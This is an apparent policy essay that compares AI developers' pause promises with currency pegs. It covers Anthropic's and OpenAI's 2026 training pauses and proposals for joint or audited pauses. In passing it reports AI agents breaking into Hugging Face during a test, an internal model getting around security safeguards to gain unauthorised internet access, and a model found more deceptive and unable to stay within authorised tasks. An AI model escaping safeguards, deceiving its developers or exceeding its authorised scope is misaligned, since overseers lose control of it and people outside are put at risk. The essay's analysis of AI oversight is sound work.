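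In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet.

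He proposed three steps, only the first of which Anthropic took on unconditionally:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support.
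3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He also argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led China, and that if they slowed further, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He later put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

The other leaders' endorsements, as Berkowitz quotes them, contained no dates or limits. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their statements were only a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season trick.

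Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company that decides by itself to delay a model faces much less legal risk than companies that agree to do so together.

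### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had paused once before the September statements. Axios reported that on 18 August, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models without any live internet connection.

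The *Preparedness Framework* ties its requirements to what a model can do. A model's escape onto the internet did not clearly trigger them, so management seems to have chosen to stop without being required to.

On 28 September, during the second pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A safety standard did stop this release, but it was an internal one and not a public promise to pause. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

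OpenAI's rivals were close throughout. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the highest score on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities until 9 November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it. About a week later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly the same score as Claude Fable 5.2.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision.

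Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz describes this wait as experimental.

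Anthropic had declared its automated-research threshold met less than three weeks earlier, but its policy does not appear to have required the delay, which Amodei presented as voluntary. The first situation in the appendix requires clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence that all such rivals have the risk under control, which would have been hard to argue after that summer's events at OpenAI.

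He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up almost half the lead. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post were less sure. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside the company would probably expose it. A third pointed out that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much, so Anthropic would lose less ground by delaying.

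In November, one of the two main reasons given for the delay was the security of Anthropic's weights. This was a change from the spring, when Mowshowitz had understood Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, to say that Anthropic should not slow down merely because it could not prevent the theft of its weights.

Amodei did not return to the 2023 promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He asks for laws imposing speed limits on the whole industry. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

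Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, and sometimes does not. In April he had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt itself by doing so. A six-week delay may hurt a developer in this race, but it is hard to call it an extended period unless it continues beyond January.

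## How far pause promises resemble pegs

A government with a peg and a developer with a pause promise have both made a public commitment that may cost most to keep just when others are relying on it. Applied to developers, the argument runs like this:

1. A pause costs a developer more when rivals are close behind.
2. Models tend to cross danger thresholds when progress is fast and rivals are close.
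3. The cost of breaking the promise does not rise to match.
4. A pause promise is therefore weakest when it matters most.

David Manheim wrote that a lone AI company's announcement of a halt is "not credible without assurances". Bensinger thought this too strong in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*. Others have disagreed about how rivals would respond to a pause. Applying currency-crisis models to this debate is an inference, and there have been too few pauses to test it properly.

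### Why close rivals make a pause expensive

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) likewise argues that developers need a lead and some market power to be able to accept delays for safety. A three-month pause would leave a developer with a one-year lead still nine months ahead, but would put one with a two-month lead a month behind.

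Anthropic's proposals fit this premise. It will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The company would apparently accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

A pause by one developer also achieves less when rivals are close behind. If another developer is two months behind and carries on, the public gains at most two months before somebody has an equally dangerous model. Pegs don't really have this problem, since Danish exporters benefit from a stable krone whether or not Sweden pegs its own currency.

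### When models cross danger thresholds

Faster progress brings thresholds closer together in time. Suppose they are 10 points apart on some index of AI capabilities. A developer gaining 14 points a year reaches one about every nine months, and at twice that pace it reaches one about every four months. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can itself trigger Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

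Whether rivals will be close at that moment is less certain. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a pledge by researchers, used public capability scores to estimate that the developers he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader. But a developer whose models do much of its research could pull away, because each improvement would speed up the next. It would then give up less by pausing, just as the danger grew. In 2026 fast progress and close rivals went together, but one year is not enough to show that they always will.

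Fast progress also makes a pause more useful. Amodei argued in September that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that believes this has a stronger reason to pause at a threshold than it had three years ago.

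### Whether breaking the promise costs more in a close race

A developer that breaks its word may lose the trust of regulators, customers and its own staff. Staff trust matters a good deal because the industry competes for a small number of researchers. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

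None of this clearly grows as rivals get closer. Alaga and Schuett warned in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper for the policy group GovAI, that public pressure could fade if pauses were rare, and that the profit from a model could be large enough to outweigh any concern for reputation. Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026. Less than seven months later, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described the company as winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

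But Anthropic changed its policy openly, before a pause was due. A developer that crossed its own threshold and carried on might suffer far more for it, especially soon after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. This premise has the least evidence of the three. The conclusion is most likely to hold for a developer whose close rivals are not pausing and whose customers and regulators are not alarmed.

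### A developer's gap, with invented numbers

Krugman's comparison between the harm from keeping a peg and the harm from leaving it translates fairly directly.

| In a currency peg | In a pause promise |
|---|---|
| Gap between the pegged rate and the rate the government would choose | Months by which the developer trails the position it would hold if it had promised nothing |
| Harm from each point of the gap (a) | Customers, staff and influence lost with each month of lag |
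| Extra harm if people expect a devaluation (b) | Extra harm if rivals expect the pause to fail and so keep racing |
| Exit cost (C) | Lost trust and legal penalties |
| Reserves | A technical lead over rivals |

Suppose each month of pausing adds a month of lag. The developer resumes early once

((a + b) × months paused)² > C

where b counts only if rivals doubt the promise. In the invented figures below, a is 1 when rivals are far behind and 3 when they are close, and b is 1.

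| Rivals | Exit cost | Longest pause if rivals trust the promise | Longest pause if they doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 36 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Close | 36 | 2 months | 1½ months |
| Close | 144 | 4 months | 3 months |

If making the model safe takes three months, the developer can finish the work when rivals are far behind. When they are close, it gives up after two months at most, unless something raises its exit cost. If the close rivals agreed to pause as well, and this cut the harm from each month of lag from 3 to 1, the longest pause would rise from two months to six. Without their agreement, a six-month pause would require an exit cost nine times as high, or three times as high if harm grew in simple proportion to the lag.

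The term b is the weakest part of the translation from pegs to pauses. Trust makes a peg easier to keep, but it may make a pause harder to keep, because customers have more reason to leave if they expect a long pause than if they expect the developer to give in next week. Rivals who expect a long pause might pause too, or they might try to overtake the developer. So b may be negative for some audiences, in which case their doubt would help the developer hold out.

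### What the currency cases suggest

Masson and Drazen found that a tough defence can make a peg less credible if it does lasting damage. A pause may weaken the promise to pause in the same way. Suppose a rival's models speed up its research by 10% every month. During a three-month pause, the rival makes as much progress as it would have made in 3.3 months at the old pace (1 + 1.1 + 1.21), so the developer that paused falls behind by more than three months' work. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position.

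Progress can also build up during a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky warned in 2023 that developers might still improve their methods and buy more hardware during a temporary ban on large training runs, so that progress after the ban could be much faster than if nobody had paused. Alaga and Schuett raise the same concern about restrictions that cover only the size of models.

A pause does less damage if the developer uses the time well. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests moving staff to safety work and products during a pause instead of dismissing them. If the work solves the problem that triggered the pause, the developer can resume with a safer model and may not need to stop again soon.

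Raising the penalty for breaking a pause promise may lead developers to hide breaches they would otherwise have made openly. Argentina's dollar debts raised the penalty for leaving its peg, but Argentina could only put off devaluing. A developer facing a ruinous penalty can also avoid declaring that it has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund think the escape clause in Anthropic's old policy would have similarly tempted Anthropic to argue that a release added little risk even when it added a lot.

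Several writers already treat a technical lead much as a central bank treats reserves. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) hopes for a global pause but wants a fallback if governments do not agree to one. The safety-minded developers at the front would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts, "burn the lead" on alignment research, and release their models just before a less careful rival catches up. This plan also requires the developers to be willing to use up their lead when the time comes, and Sweden's second defence in 1992 shows that having the means to hold out is not enough.

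A central bank can usually accumulate dollar reserves without weakening its own currency, but a developer builds a lead by making AI more powerful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Alexander's plan amounts in practice to accelerating (Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*). The lead may also be too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

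The invented figures also suggest that rivals' support would help a pause last, as German support helped the franc. But a developer that joins a pause can later leave it, just as Germany stopped supporting the lira.

### Where the comparison fails

No speculator profits directly when a developer breaks a pause promise. An investor who sells a pegged currency gains if the peg breaks, and each sale makes the peg harder to defend. A rival that doubts a pause just carries on with its own work. An investor could sell the developer's shares, but they might well rise if the developer resumed training. Pause promises are therefore much less exposed to sudden attack than pegs, and the models of self-fulfilling crises that explain so much about pegs are probably of little use for understanding pauses.

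No daily price shows how far people trust a pause promise, as the interest premium roughly does for a peg, so the promise could also lose all its credibility without any public sign. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to Parekh. But the announcement also contained proposals that would slow every developer, and a share price reflects profits as well as trust in the promise.

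Pegs tend to end in a visible break because anyone can check an exchange rate. A pause promise can weaken for years without such a break, and outsiders may never learn that the developer has broken it. The developer usually writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. It can also revise the threshold before reaching it, as Anthropic did several times. Even an outside test may examine the wrong model. Alaga and Schuett note that auditors examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released.

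A peg also binds every day, whereas a pause promise binds a developer only when a model crosses a threshold. Hong Kong's record since 1983 therefore contains thousands of days on which the government kept its word. Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months without forcing a pause, which is weak evidence of what the company would have done if a pause had been required. Reputation models such as Barro and Gordon's rely on repeated tests, and developers have had hardly any.

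Pegs and pauses also differ in who is harmed when they are abandoned. A devaluation mostly hurts the country's own savers and borrowers, who can vote the government out, whereas a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, most of whom have no say in the developer's decision. The developer weighs the customers it would lose by pausing against the trust it would lose by resuming, and leaves out most of the possible harm. A government may keep a peg too long because it fears embarrassment, but a developer is more likely to abandon a pause too early because others bear the risk.

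Leaving a bad peg can be right. Britain recovered after leaving its peg in September 1992, and a developer might be right to resume if a threshold measured something harmless, or if its pause only let a careless rival take the lead. But Britain could reverse a mistaken devaluation, or at least recover from it, while some of the disasters that pause promises are meant to prevent would be permanent. Anthropic also replaced its promise mainly with reports that it writes itself, rather than with a target that anyone could check, like the one Britain adopted after its peg.

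### Whether the pauses of 2026 refute the argument

Developers paused three times between August and November 2026, although they had close rivals. The strong version of the argument, that competition prevents any pause, is therefore wrong.

The pauses are much weaker evidence against the claim that promises are weak, because no published promise clearly required them. Anthropic had withdrawn the most explicit promise less than nine months before it declared a threshold that might have triggered that promise. The argument predicts this sequence, though a single case could have other causes.

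The pauses also lasted only weeks, and Anthropic had less to lose by waiting because OpenAI had suffered setbacks of its own. A tougher test would be a pause that began when a published condition was met, outlasted the developer's lead, and continued even though rivals refused to join.

The 2026 pauses may suggest that discretion works better than promises, since managers can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. But a regulator or a rival deciding whether to slow down needs some idea of what the developer will do next time, which discretion does not provide.

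### Designs that might hold better

Obstfeld's work on escape clauses suggests that a promise should depend on a condition the promiser does not control. For a pause, outsiders would judge whether a model has crossed the threshold that triggers it. Alaga and Schuett recommend that these outsiders keep some test questions secret, so that developers cannot train models to pass.

Amodei compares the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. He is right that evaluators cannot order a pause, but they can make a breach harder to hide. This raises the penalty for exit somewhat and removes one of the main differences between a pause and a peg.

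Alaga and Schuett's main proposal is a joint pause. Outsiders or the developers themselves test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models, and the other developers, once notified, pause their similar models too. They resume after someone has analysed the problem and put safeguards in place. The paper compares four versions:

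| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Nobody can enforce it |
| Contract among developers | The other developers | The developers together | It may break antitrust law |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
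| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and regulators may be lenient |

Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor particularly promising and think the law should eventually require pauses. The auditor might also ease the antitrust problem, because each developer would sign a separate agreement and rivals would not have to discuss their plans with each other. They leave the antitrust question to lawyers and concede that nobody has yet tested whether a joint pause would have the benefits they expect.

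Another weakness of a contract is that a developer can pay the penalty and carry on. If a three-month pause would cost it $5 billion and the fine is $1 billion, it saves $4 billion by breaking the agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest linking the fine to revenue, so that it grows with the developer's business. A legal duty would impose the same delay on every developer in the country, so waiting would harm each of them less, but it would not bind developers abroad.

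Developers would also be tempted to misuse joint pauses. The leading developer might report a false alarm to hold back its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. Karpf observed that the company proposing to slow down was the one in the lead, which shows how quickly suspicion arises, even if the company is sincere. Alaga and Schuett want open test methods and protection for whistleblowers, though openness conflicts with keeping test questions secret.

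The gold standard's escape clause never specified how long a suspension could last, and pause promises need a clear test for resuming as well as for stopping. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the test for resuming stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with more varied evaluations. They expect other developers to want to resume before the developer whose model failed, which is a reason to let a third party decide when to resume.

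Irving proposes a pause that one company starts alone and ends if others do not follow. If the company announced this condition in advance, resuming would not break the promise. He admits that a conditional promise is hard to carry out, because managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing. A fixed date and a condition that outsiders can verify, such as whether auditors have confirmed that two named rivals stopped training, would remove some of the ambiguity.

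The proposed researchers' pledge avoids the problem of going first. Researchers would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at every leading developer signed too. A website would keep the signers' names secret and publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company. Everyone could then see support growing, and these counts would come closer to a daily measure of credibility than anything developers now publish. Those who sign would risk losing their jobs and, if they work abroad, their visas.

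Developers could also promise less, just as the government in Barro and Gordon's model could keep a modest promise about inflation but not a strict one. A developer that promised to stop for up to six weeks whenever an outside auditor found a specified danger would offer far less than Anthropic did in 2023. But it would be more likely to keep its word in a close race, and each short pause would give outsiders some evidence about whether to trust a promise of a longer one.
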